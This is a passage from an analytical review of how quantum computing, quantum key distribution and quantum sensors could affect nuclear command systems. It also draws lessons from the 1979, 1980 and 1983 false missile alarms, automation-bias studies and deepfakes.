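The quantum part of the inventory is much shorter than the AI part. There seems to be no public evidence that any state has put a quantum computer, a quantum communication link or one of the newer quantum sensors into its NC3. Because of secrecy, this is only weak evidence that none has. In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, Krause, Peh and Warren rate Russia's quantum capabilities as rudimentary and China's as considerably better, but they find little public information on how China's military would use them.

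The atomic clock, an older device, does belong on the list. It is a quantum device because it keeps time by the frequency of radiation that makes an atom jump between two energy levels. American GPS satellites have carried atomic clocks for decades, and they also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions for the US warning system. In January 2016, a fault in the GPS ground software put the universal time broadcast by some satellites off by 13 microseconds, which set off hours of alarms in telecommunications equipment even though the atomic clocks were working normally. A reviewer therefore has to test the software around a quantum device as well as the device itself.

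Other quantum technologies are at different stages of development. Companies already sell equipment for quantum key distribution, and China operates a long-distance network that uses it. Quantum navigation sensors are being tested, including one that the United States launched on its X-37B military spaceplane in August 2025. Quantum computers run small experiments, but one that could break today's encryption is still only a projection.

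### What a quantum computer could read or forge

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that share no secret agree on one over an open line. It also lets anyone check a digital signature without being able to produce one. Its security depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard to reverse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that reverses them. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, note that it threatened the three main public-key schemes then in use. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the other two depend on discrete logarithms, one in modular arithmetic and the other on elliptic curves.

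To factor a number *N* with Shor's method, one picks a smaller number *g* and divides *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on by *N*. The remainders eventually repeat. For *N* = 15 and *g* = 7, they are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, a period of four. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 each share a factor with 15, which is 3 for 48 and 5 for 50. For a number of 617 digits, the size used in RSA-2048, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer works on a superposition of exponents and makes the wrong periods largely cancel out.

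Shor's algorithm does not apply to symmetric encryption, in which both ends already hold the same secret key. The best general quantum attack is Grover's search algorithm, which reduces the work of finding a 256-bit key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, still far too many to be practical. In *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates*, Nasir and Ahmad (2026) tried to estimate the resources needed to attack the symmetric cipher AES-256, but the number of operations overflowed the counter in one of the standard estimating programs.

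An intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, if the messages relied on a vulnerable public-key method. It might learn war plans, submarine patrol habits or the layout of the command network, but it could not alter anything by reading old messages. It could forge digital signatures only if it had the computer while recipients still accepted the old, vulnerable kind. It could then pass off a false message or a malicious software update as genuine. A state can prevent such forgery by replacing its signatures in time, but it cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

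How much either danger matters depends on what NC3 uses, and governments publish little about that. Launch crews compare orders with sealed codes they already hold, so Shor's algorithm would not help a forger at that step. The surrounding computers are more likely to use public-key methods, which can distribute keys, identify staff and sign software.

The best-known current quantum computer design would take about five days to break each key, so a forger could not break one within Blair's half-hour timetable. The forger would have to target a key that stays in use for months or years, such as one that signs software. At five days per key, a machine could break about 73 keys a year, so if a network made a fresh key for every session, an eavesdropper would have to choose very carefully which sessions to attack.

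### The machine needed to break RSA-2048

Physical qubits make so many errors that engineers have to combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would take one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, or hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones. News reports that give a qubit count without specifying logical or physical can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

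In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered the estimate to under a million qubits but lengthened the run to just under a week. He kept the same assumptions about the hardware, including one error per thousand operations. Much of the saving comes from doing the arithmetic separately for thousands of small prime numbers and keeping only the leading 33 bits of the running total. His design also stores each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. His detailed count is 897,864 qubits and just under five days, and he rounded both figures up to leave some slack.

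Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Other researchers soon changed those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) assumes superconducting qubits with many more connections. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move, which allows denser error correction but makes each step about a thousand times slower. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Alice & Bob, use "cat" qubits, a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

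| Estimate | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Superconducting, more connections | 139,000 | A week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Superconducting, more connections | Under 100,000 | A month |
| Cain and colleagues | Movable atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
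| Cain and colleagues | Movable atoms | 11,000–14,000 | Years at best |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, with connections that leave the plane of the chip, and relies on error-correcting codes that nobody has yet simulated extensively. Such a device might be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. The cat-qubit figure requires qubits that go about 100 years without the kind of error they are designed to suppress, far longer than anyone has measured. If they last only about an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits.

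In the newest result, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for more efficient circuits. Their circuit needs fewer than one billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's main design. These gates take especially large resources to protect from errors. However, the new circuit uses more logical qubits, 2,433 compared with about 1,400 in Gidney's.

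Nasir and Ahmad think all such figures are too precise. They applied error rates measured on large superconducting chips, with a median of about four per thousand operations, to the 2019 circuit. The typical requirement rose to 4.6 times the usual estimate, and the top of their 90% range is forty times the bottom. Their error rate is somewhat pessimistic, since it includes older chips and is raised by 30% to allow for labs publishing their better results. A government building a codebreaking machine would start from the best chip available, but even Google's Willow makes three errors per thousand operations, three times the rate usually assumed.

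The largest existing machines are far smaller than this. IBM made a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023 and has since concentrated on smaller, better ones. Its current best, Nighthawk, has 120, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). Willow has 105 qubits, and Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine, Helios, has 98. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have computed with up to 500 neutral atoms and have trapped 6,100 without computing with them.

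Error rates are improving faster than qubit counts. In October 2026 Quantinuum announced that logical qubits on Helios had stored information with about five errors per million rounds of checking. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Willow in comparable tests. But Gidney's design allows only one error in 10¹⁵ rounds for each logical qubit. Errors on Helios fell about twelvefold with each increase in the size of the code, so nine more increases would close the gap if the pattern held, but Quantinuum has tested only three sizes. Storing information is easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports about seven errors per 100,000 uses for a simple operation between two logical qubits.

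The US Department of Energy wants a machine with 100 logical qubits that can perform 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. IBM has demonstrated up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. One run of Gidney's calculation needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million Toffoli gates, and he expects to need nine runs. A machine that met the 2028 target would have about a fourteenth of the logical qubits and perhaps one seven-thousandth of the operations needed for one run. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He still supports phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030 and banning them after 2035, because he does not want security to depend on progress being slow.

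RSA-2048 is also an imperfect benchmark for a nuclear command system. The older rules of the US National Security Agency (NSA) for national security networks require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Gidney estimates that breaking a 3,072-bit key takes about 46% more logical qubits and three times as many Toffoli gates as breaking RSA-2048. The same rules allow elliptic curves, which are easier to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve would take half a million qubits on simple superconducting hardware, and Cain and colleagues estimate that this kind of attack would take tens of minutes. The NSA's rules call for a 384-bit curve, which would take more computing resources to break.

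### "100 trillion times faster"

The European Leadership Network framework takes its figure for the speed of quantum computers from an earlier round of the same project. The figure very probably originated in a result that a Chinese team published in *Science* in December 2020, because the numbers match. The team's optical machine, Jiuzhang, completed a task in 200 seconds that they estimated would take a leading supercomputer hundreds of millions of years, about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) times as long.

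The task was Gaussian boson sampling. The team sent specially prepared light through a fixed arrangement of mirrors and beam splitters and recorded which detectors fired. Each run produced one random pattern of detections, and the probabilities of these patterns are extremely hard to calculate. Jiuzhang could not factor a number, analyse a radar track or encrypt a message. Its speed advantage was also measured against the best classical method known at the time. In 2021 Bulmer and colleagues found a better method that would take several months, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 100 trillion to tens of thousands.

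A quantum computer would be extremely slow at ordinary arithmetic. Gidney allows two milliseconds for one addition of 33-bit numbers, or 500 additions a second, while a laptop performs billions. The quantum computer would still be faster at factoring because Shor's algorithm needs vastly fewer steps. Bianco and Paul conclude from the figure that speed will come to dominate in a contest of "machine vs machine". That would require a similar shortcut for nuclear command tasks. Krause and colleagues likewise expect quantum computers to improve Chinese real-time planning. That may happen eventually, but the known quantum methods promise modest gains for most planning problems, and slow error-corrected operations could cancel those gains.

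### Faults from replacing the encryption

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST published its first three standards for these methods in 2024. According to a headline summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum* news feed, which credits The Record, the NSA wants owners of classified and military networks to move faster after AI companies disclosed findings about cryptography, although officials saw no immediate, widespread threat.

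The new methods may be weak. In July 2022 NIST selected the encryption method SIKE for further study, and within a month two mathematicians had broken a version of it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer. NIST had not approved SIKE for use, so no network lost its protection, but experts had examined it for years without finding this attack. The standards NIST has approved use different mathematics. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend combining an old method with a new one during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both. This requires more software, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

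A more ordinary problem is that post-quantum messages are larger. When Google turned on a post-quantum method by default in its Chrome browser in 2024, some servers and firewalls dropped the connection because their designers had assumed that the opening message would fit into one packet. Some nuclear communications links are far slower than the internet. An elliptic-curve signature of the size the NSA requires takes up 96 bytes, while its replacement under the NSA's new rules takes up 4,627. Over a very-low-frequency radio link at 300 bits a second, the old signature would take less than three seconds to send and the new one about two minutes. Nothing public suggests that submarine launch orders carry signatures of this kind, but a designer who added one without checking the link's speed could use up much of the president's decision time.

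Some of the new signatures also require careful record-keeping. For signing software, the NSA recommends a type built from a long list of keys, each of which may be used only once. Two signatures from the same key can reveal enough for an attacker to forge another. If technicians restore the signing computer from last week's backup, it may start using last week's keys again. Everything would appear to work, and only someone who kept a separate record of used keys would notice the reuse.

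During the changeover, a genuine message can also fail because only one end has the new software or because a certificate is missing. Most of these faults make a computer reject a genuine message, so they could block a legitimate order. Sending orders over several routes reduces that danger, unless engineers create a common-cause failure by installing the same faulty cryptographic software on every route in the same month.

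### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses single photons (particles of light) to give two users the same secret key, which they then use in ordinary symmetric encryption. In the original 1984 protocol, the sender encodes each random bit in the polarisation of a photon, choosing at random between an upright and a diagonal alignment. The receiver also picks one of these alignments at random for each measurement. Both users then announce their alignments over an ordinary channel and keep the bits for which they matched, about half of them.

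An eavesdropper who measures the photons on the way has to guess the alignments too. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess makes the receiver's bit random, so the eavesdropper causes errors in a quarter of the bits the users keep. If they compare 50 of those bits, the probability of finding no error is (3/4)⁵⁰, less than one in a million. Physicists have proved that the ideal protocol is secure against any computer, including a quantum one.

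The proof assumes that the two users know they are talking to each other. Otherwise, an intruder between them could run the protocol separately with each one. QKD cannot authenticate the users by itself, so they need either a secret they already share or a digital signature, which should be post-quantum.

The proof also assumes ideal equipment. In 2010 researchers showed that they could use bright light to control the detectors in two commercial systems and learn the key without causing the expected errors. Manufacturers responded with countermeasures, and theorists have since designed protocols that stay secure even if an enemy controls the detectors. These protocols still require the light source to behave as its makers believe, so a reviewer would have to test it.

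Noise is the more likely fault. A vibrating fibre or a badly aligned detector causes errors that users cannot distinguish from eavesdropping, and above an error rate of about 11% the original protocol produces no key. An enemy can also block the key by cutting the fibre or shining light into it. An officer would then see the link go down with a warning of possible interception, and in a crisis might mistake a loose connector for espionage.

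Distance also limits quantum key distribution, because fibre loses photons. Good fibre passes about 1% of them over 100 kilometres and one in a million over 300. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai therefore uses 32 relay stations, each of which handles the key in readable form and so needs guards. Satellites reduce the losses, and Krause and colleagues described China as the only power with a quantum satellite. None of these links works over the radio waves that now carry orders to submarines at patrol depth.

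The NSA does not support QKD for American national security systems and does not expect to approve any QKD products unless manufacturers overcome several limitations. It says that QKD needs separate authentication and special equipment, relays add cost and insider risk, real hardware is hard to validate, and links can be disrupted. It considers post-quantum cryptography cheaper and easier to maintain. Supporters reply that QKD would remain secure if a mathematical discovery broke the post-quantum standards, and that a link that stops working is better than one that leaks. These arguments make a reasonable case for using QKD as an additional source of keys between two fixed headquarters, but a poor one for using it to send launch orders, which must arrive even while someone is attacking the link.

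### How quantum sensors work and err

In an atomic magnetometer, a laser lines up the spins of atoms in a vapour, and the surrounding magnetic field makes them rotate at a rate proportional to its strength. For caesium the rate is about 3.5 turns a second for each nanotesla, or about 175,000 turns a second in the Earth's field of roughly 50,000 nanotesla. The instrument measures this rate very precisely, but the total field it gives includes contributions from the aircraft's engines, the rocks below and activity on the sun. Most errors come from subtracting these contributions badly.

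A quantum gravity sensor drops a cloud of very cold atoms and uses laser pulses to split and recombine the quantum wave of each atom. The two parts get out of step by an angle

φ = *k* *g* *T*²,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *T* is the time between pulses and *k* depends on the laser. Doubling the time makes the sensor four times as sensitive, but gives vibration longer to spoil the measurement. The sensor also gives the angle without the number of complete turns, much as a clock face gives the hour without the date. Engineers use an ordinary accelerometer to supply the missing number. If that accelerometer is wrong by one turn, the combined reading will be wrong by a fixed amount and may look perfectly healthy.

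The same technique can measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation. A navigation computer adds up these movements from a known starting point, so small steady errors accumulate. A gyroscope that drifts by a thousandth of a degree an hour would put a submarine's calculated position out by about 100 metres after one hour and between two and three kilometres after a day. Better sensors would let the submarine go longer without a satellite fix, which would help it stay hidden. A faulty sensor would reduce missile accuracy without raising a false alarm. The engineering problem is to make the sensors work as well on a moving vehicle as they do in the laboratory, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on this in 2025.

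### Finding submarines

Bianco and Paul list submarine tracking among the parts of NC3 that hybrid quantum and classical computers could compromise. A computer can only process what a sensor has detected, so the claim depends on how much signal a submarine gives off. Its steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and at a distance the disturbance falls roughly with the cube of the range:

*B*(*r*) = *B*₀ (*r*₀/*r*)³.

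A submarine's magnetic signal falls to one-eighth of its strength when its distance from the magnetometer doubles. At ten times the distance, the magnetometer has to detect a signal a thousand times weaker.

In 2017 *New Scientist* reported an estimate that a new Chinese superconducting magnetometer might detect a submarine from six kilometres. Suppose an existing aircraft detects a submarine at 500 metres, where the signal is one nanotesla (a round number for illustration). At six kilometres the signal would be 1,728 times weaker, or about 0.0006 nanotesla. Some magnetometers can measure a field that small in a shielded room. At sea, waves and natural variations in the Earth's field often cause disturbances of a tenth of a nanotesla or more, over a hundred times the signal. A more sensitive instrument also measures these disturbances more accurately. Anti-submarine aircraft have carried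 atomic magnetometers since the Cold War, so the quantum sensor is not in itself new.

Detecting submarines by their gravity is even less promising. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so its gravitational pull nearly equals that of the water it replaces. The small difference comes from the uneven distribution of weight inside the hull. For a 10,000-tonne submarine with its centre of mass 30 centimetres below the centre of the displaced water, the disturbance 100 metres above it would be about four parts in 100 billion of normal gravity. Shipborne gravity sensors are accurate only to about one part in a million.

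The argument that the oceans will become transparent is stronger when it rests on many sensors working together than on the range of one. The main obstacle is background noise, which software could reduce by comparing readings from magnetometers carried close to the surface by many cheap drones. Natural disturbances affect neighbouring sensors in much the same way, so the software could subtract what the readings have in common and keep the local anomaly. It could then combine the result with sonar and satellite images, and learn from experience which patterns are harmless.

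The cube law limits even a good network. If 100 sensors in one area have independent errors, averaging their readings makes the group ten times as sensitive as one sensor but only about doubles the range. Covering a million square kilometres of ocean with sensors that each reach one kilometre would take about 250,000 of them, all needing power, communications and replacement. At a range of six kilometres, the number falls to about 7,000, which a rich state might just be able to afford. A line across a strait 100 kilometres wide would need only about 50 of the one-kilometre sensors.

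Quantum magnetometers are therefore a credible threat in straits and outside submarine bases, where a rival could detect a submarine and then follow it by other means. They are unlikely to reveal a whole fleet in the open ocean by themselves, but a government may begin to fear for its submarines long before a sensor can find them. The threat also differs between states. Britain normally keeps one armed submarine on patrol, so losing it would remove the country's entire force at sea.

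### Do quantum systems hallucinate?

Bianco and Paul apply the word "hallucinations" to quantum systems as well as to AI. Quantum computers sometimes give wrong answers because their operations can fail and their measurements are partly random. This hardly matters in factoring, since anyone can multiply the factors and compare the result with the original number. A quantum simulation or planning calculation may have no such quick check, so its users would have to repeat it or test the method on problems with known answers.

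A faulty QKD link usually produces no key at all. The quantum fault closest to an AI hallucination is a gravity sensor reading that is off by one full phase cycle, because it may be wrong yet look precise. But engineers can calculate the possible sizes of this error in advance and check for them, which they cannot do for a language model's fabrications.

The word fits better when machine learning interprets a quantum sensor's data. A classifier trained to find submarines in magnetic noise could report a submarine with high confidence where there are only waves and rock. The magnetometer would be working correctly, so the reviewer should test the classifier as an AI component, including on data from unfamiliar seas and solar storms.

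## Tracing how operators act on a fault

The reviewer next follows each fault on the list to the people who would receive its output, and writes down the answers to five questions:

- What does the screen show, and what does the software leave off it?
- What will a trained operator believe on seeing it, in calm times and in a crisis?
- What do the rules tell the operator to do, and which actions then start automatically?
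- How many minutes are there before the next step that is hard to reverse?
- What else could reveal the mistake, and would it arrive in time?

Three false alarms from the Cold War are good cases to practise on. In each one, officers had a few minutes to decide whether a machine was wrong, though none of the machines used machine learning. The American records are unusually full, while the evidence for the Soviet case comes mostly from what retired officers said years later.

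### November 1979: test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack that existed only in test software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the software was meant to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system, as a trial of new warning software, but the simulated missiles somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects that story. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

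American officers handled warnings in three stages. Duty officers discussed a detection in a missile display conference, senior commanders joined for a threat assessment conference, and only a missile attack conference brought in the president. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day. Another 147 display conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

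The November alarm reached the second stage. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for the president. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was fake, and they began the procedures for a real one. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post meant for the president took off without him. Within a minute, however, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw that something was wrong because they also received data directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were both working, but the satellites showed no launches, and the radars had found nothing where NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching.

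Brown reported that the officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This contradicts both accounts, and the headline probably omits a "no". Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told the president that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's version is the better evidence because he had the records in front of him, although he also had a reason to be reassuring.

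### June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In early summer 1980, a faulty chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out, so its own staff saw nothing unusual.

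The fault had appeared once before the famous alarms. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody called a conference. On 3 June the numbers came back and stayed longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 reconstruction on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces blog, combines the Senate report with declassified memos and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, to give this sequence:

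| Washington time | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC's display clears, and the crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
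| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer opens a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

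Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why staff at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed from one command post to another.

Even so, the response kept escalating after the officers had stopped believing the warning. Hart and Goldwater say the second conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The blog calls this explanation far too generous and finds no good reason for either conference. Whatever the duty officer intended, a threat assessment conference automatically set off measures to protect the forces, so an aircraft took off over the Pacific eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. It stayed up for several hours.

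The warning may also have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at about the right hour, whereas the November one came in mid-morning, and because the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200. But the chip could not have produced 250, and Gates was retelling a story he had heard from Brzezinski.

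On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as before and reproduced the error, as it had hoped. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although by then everyone had reason to distrust the display. NORAD formally ruled out an attack after three and a half minutes, but SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false number. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists this among the alarms that led to a threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says the alarm did not reach that level, and is more likely to be right.

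The chip may not be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared at one command post on 28 May. Brown also later told President Carter that the suspect circuit could not be made to fail again in tests. NORAD nevertheless changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and added a display of its outgoing warnings. Under a new rule, SAC would not move its crews until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or the sensors reported an attack directly. The Air Force also got its separate test facility, which cost $16 million. These changes dealt with the known faults, but false events continued, as GAO (1985) told Congress.

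### September 1983: Soviet satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a report of one American missile launch, followed by four more. The false alarm came from satellites, although accounts often blame Soviet radar. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had reached an infrared detector at an unlucky angle, and the software classified it as rocket plumes. Radar could not have refuted the alarm at once, because missiles from the United States would have taken many minutes to rise above the radars' horizon.

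The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors. By his own account, the computer had already passed the warning to higher headquarters, so his call told them how to interpret a warning they already had. No public evidence shows that the warning reached the Soviet leader or caused any missile forces to move. Whether Petrov prevented a war is much less certain than popular accounts suggest, since his superiors could have waited for radar confirmation whatever he reported.

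Petrov said he doubted the warning because the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, the staff who watched the satellite's visual image could not see a plume, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The last reason depends on an assumption about American plans. If the United States had started a war by firing a few missiles at Soviet communications, the same reasoning would have led him to reject a true warning.

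### Too much trust and too little

The officers in these cases had to compare a machine's output with other evidence, a task psychologists have studied. Automation bias can lead someone to act on a false machine warning, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The reverse error, called the trust gap, is trusting a machine too little.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and recorded who changed their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust AI more readily than they should. But the participants were civilians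 doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake, so the overall pattern applies to a warning crew better than the exact percentages do.

The effect can be large. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed 558 people a rapid series of images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The images were deliberately hard to remember, which made people unusually dependent on advice. A warning officer who sees only a finished summary is dependent in much the same way, but one who can look at the sensor data again is in a better position.

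Evidence from people with relevant training is scarcer. Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators with an aggressive AI adviser, a cautious one or none. The advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI advised them. Cadets resemble nuclear crews more than the public does, but they have little operational experience.

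Experience does not seem to remove the bias. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1998, Mosier and colleagues gave professional airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered a confirming sign that had not been there. Only 25 pilots took part. Shutting down one engine is a fairly safe, reversible precaution, much like sending bomber crews to their aircraft, so the experiment is probably a good guide to how nuclear crews would act in that kind of case. It is a much weaker guide to whether they would recommend a launch. No public experiment seems to have given a false AI warning to a serving nuclear crew.

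Poor training can lead operators to trust a computer too much in a real war. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. This is the best evidence here about trained operators because it comes from actual combat, but it is a single case and several other things also went wrong.

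People also lose skills that they leave to a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Working without it, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The patients differed between the two periods, so some of the drop may have other causes. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and the change took only months. An officer whose software has sorted every infrared image for two years might be no better at reading one unaided than at the start.

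In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the trust gap in experiments that let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had watched it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate than the human. The participants were students and other volunteers, whereas crews work with a system for longer and get to know its record. But crews regularly see false alarms and almost never see their system detect an attack, because attacks are so rare.

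### Why correcting one error can cause another

Commanders will want crews to be more sceptical after a false alarm, but crews may then be more sceptical of real warnings too. Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which a quarter, a half or three-quarters were true. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. When only a quarter were true, they ignored most of the alarms. If they could not tell true alarms from false ones, they would have ignored most of the true ones as well.

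SAC's new rule involved the same trade-off. Before June 1980, a duty officer sent crews to their aircraft at any indication of attack, which caused two needless alerts in four days. Waiting for a second opinion would have prevented both. But missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive within minutes, and waiting would leave the bombers less time to escape. Hart and Goldwater therefore defended the original alerts as prudent. They also wondered whether the officers, who had handled the erroneous data well, could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. An enemy could exploit the officers' trained scepticism by causing a few false alarms before attacking.

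Inserting simulated attacks into operators' displays without warning is the obvious way to train them to stay alert, and it would give them practice at spotting errors. But it would also put realistic test data into a live warning system, which is what went wrong in 1979.

Operators can believe a false warning or dismiss a true one. Helping them tell true warnings from false ones is the only way to reduce both errors together. Telling them to trust the machine more makes them dismiss fewer true warnings but believe more false ones, and telling them to trust it less does the reverse. In June 1980, the officers could compare NORAD's numbers with the sensors' own reports, so they did not have to rely on how much they trusted computers in general.

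### Deepfakes and false messages

Leaders also receive information that does not come from warning sensors, such as news reports, intelligence summaries and telephone calls. People can now fake much of it convincingly. Shanahan expects adversaries to use false audio or video of political and military leaders, and to tailor disinformation with language models, including messages inside a military's own networks.

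In an early case that involved no AI, Pakistan's defence minister read a fabricated news story in December 2016 in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and he publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and the incident did not escalate. A deepfake can be more persuasive than a written story. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers on how well people spot fabricated media and found an average accuracy of about 55%, which was not statistically different from guessing.

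A deepfake of the president's voice could not by itself launch American missiles, because the order would still have to pass the identity and code checks. The conversation before the order is less protected. A fabricated video of a rival leader declaring war, or a fake general joining a conference, could make an ambiguous warning look convincing. The president might have no time to check, because calling a general back on a known secure line takes perhaps a minute and Lewis estimates that the president would have only two or three.

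Leaders who know about deepfakes may also disbelieve a genuine message. A rival who calls during a crisis to explain an accidental launch must prove the call is real before the explanation can help. Both governments need to have a way of verifying such calls in place before a crisis starts.

### What a human in the loop must be able to do

After the 1979 and 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent an irretrievable step. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people judged the bad data correctly. The blogger concludes nearly the opposite, that a human in the loop guarantees nothing. He thinks the operators gave too much weight to a display of random numbers when other screens showed no attack.

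Both views fit the facts. People did stop every one of these alarms, but in easy conditions. The false attacks of 1979 and 1980 contradicted sensor data already on hand, and in 1980 the numbers were absurd. Neither alarm came during an acute military confrontation. Historians also know more about false alarms that ended well, because one that led to nuclear war might have left few people to study it. These cases show that people can catch errors of this sort, but not how often they would catch subtler ones.

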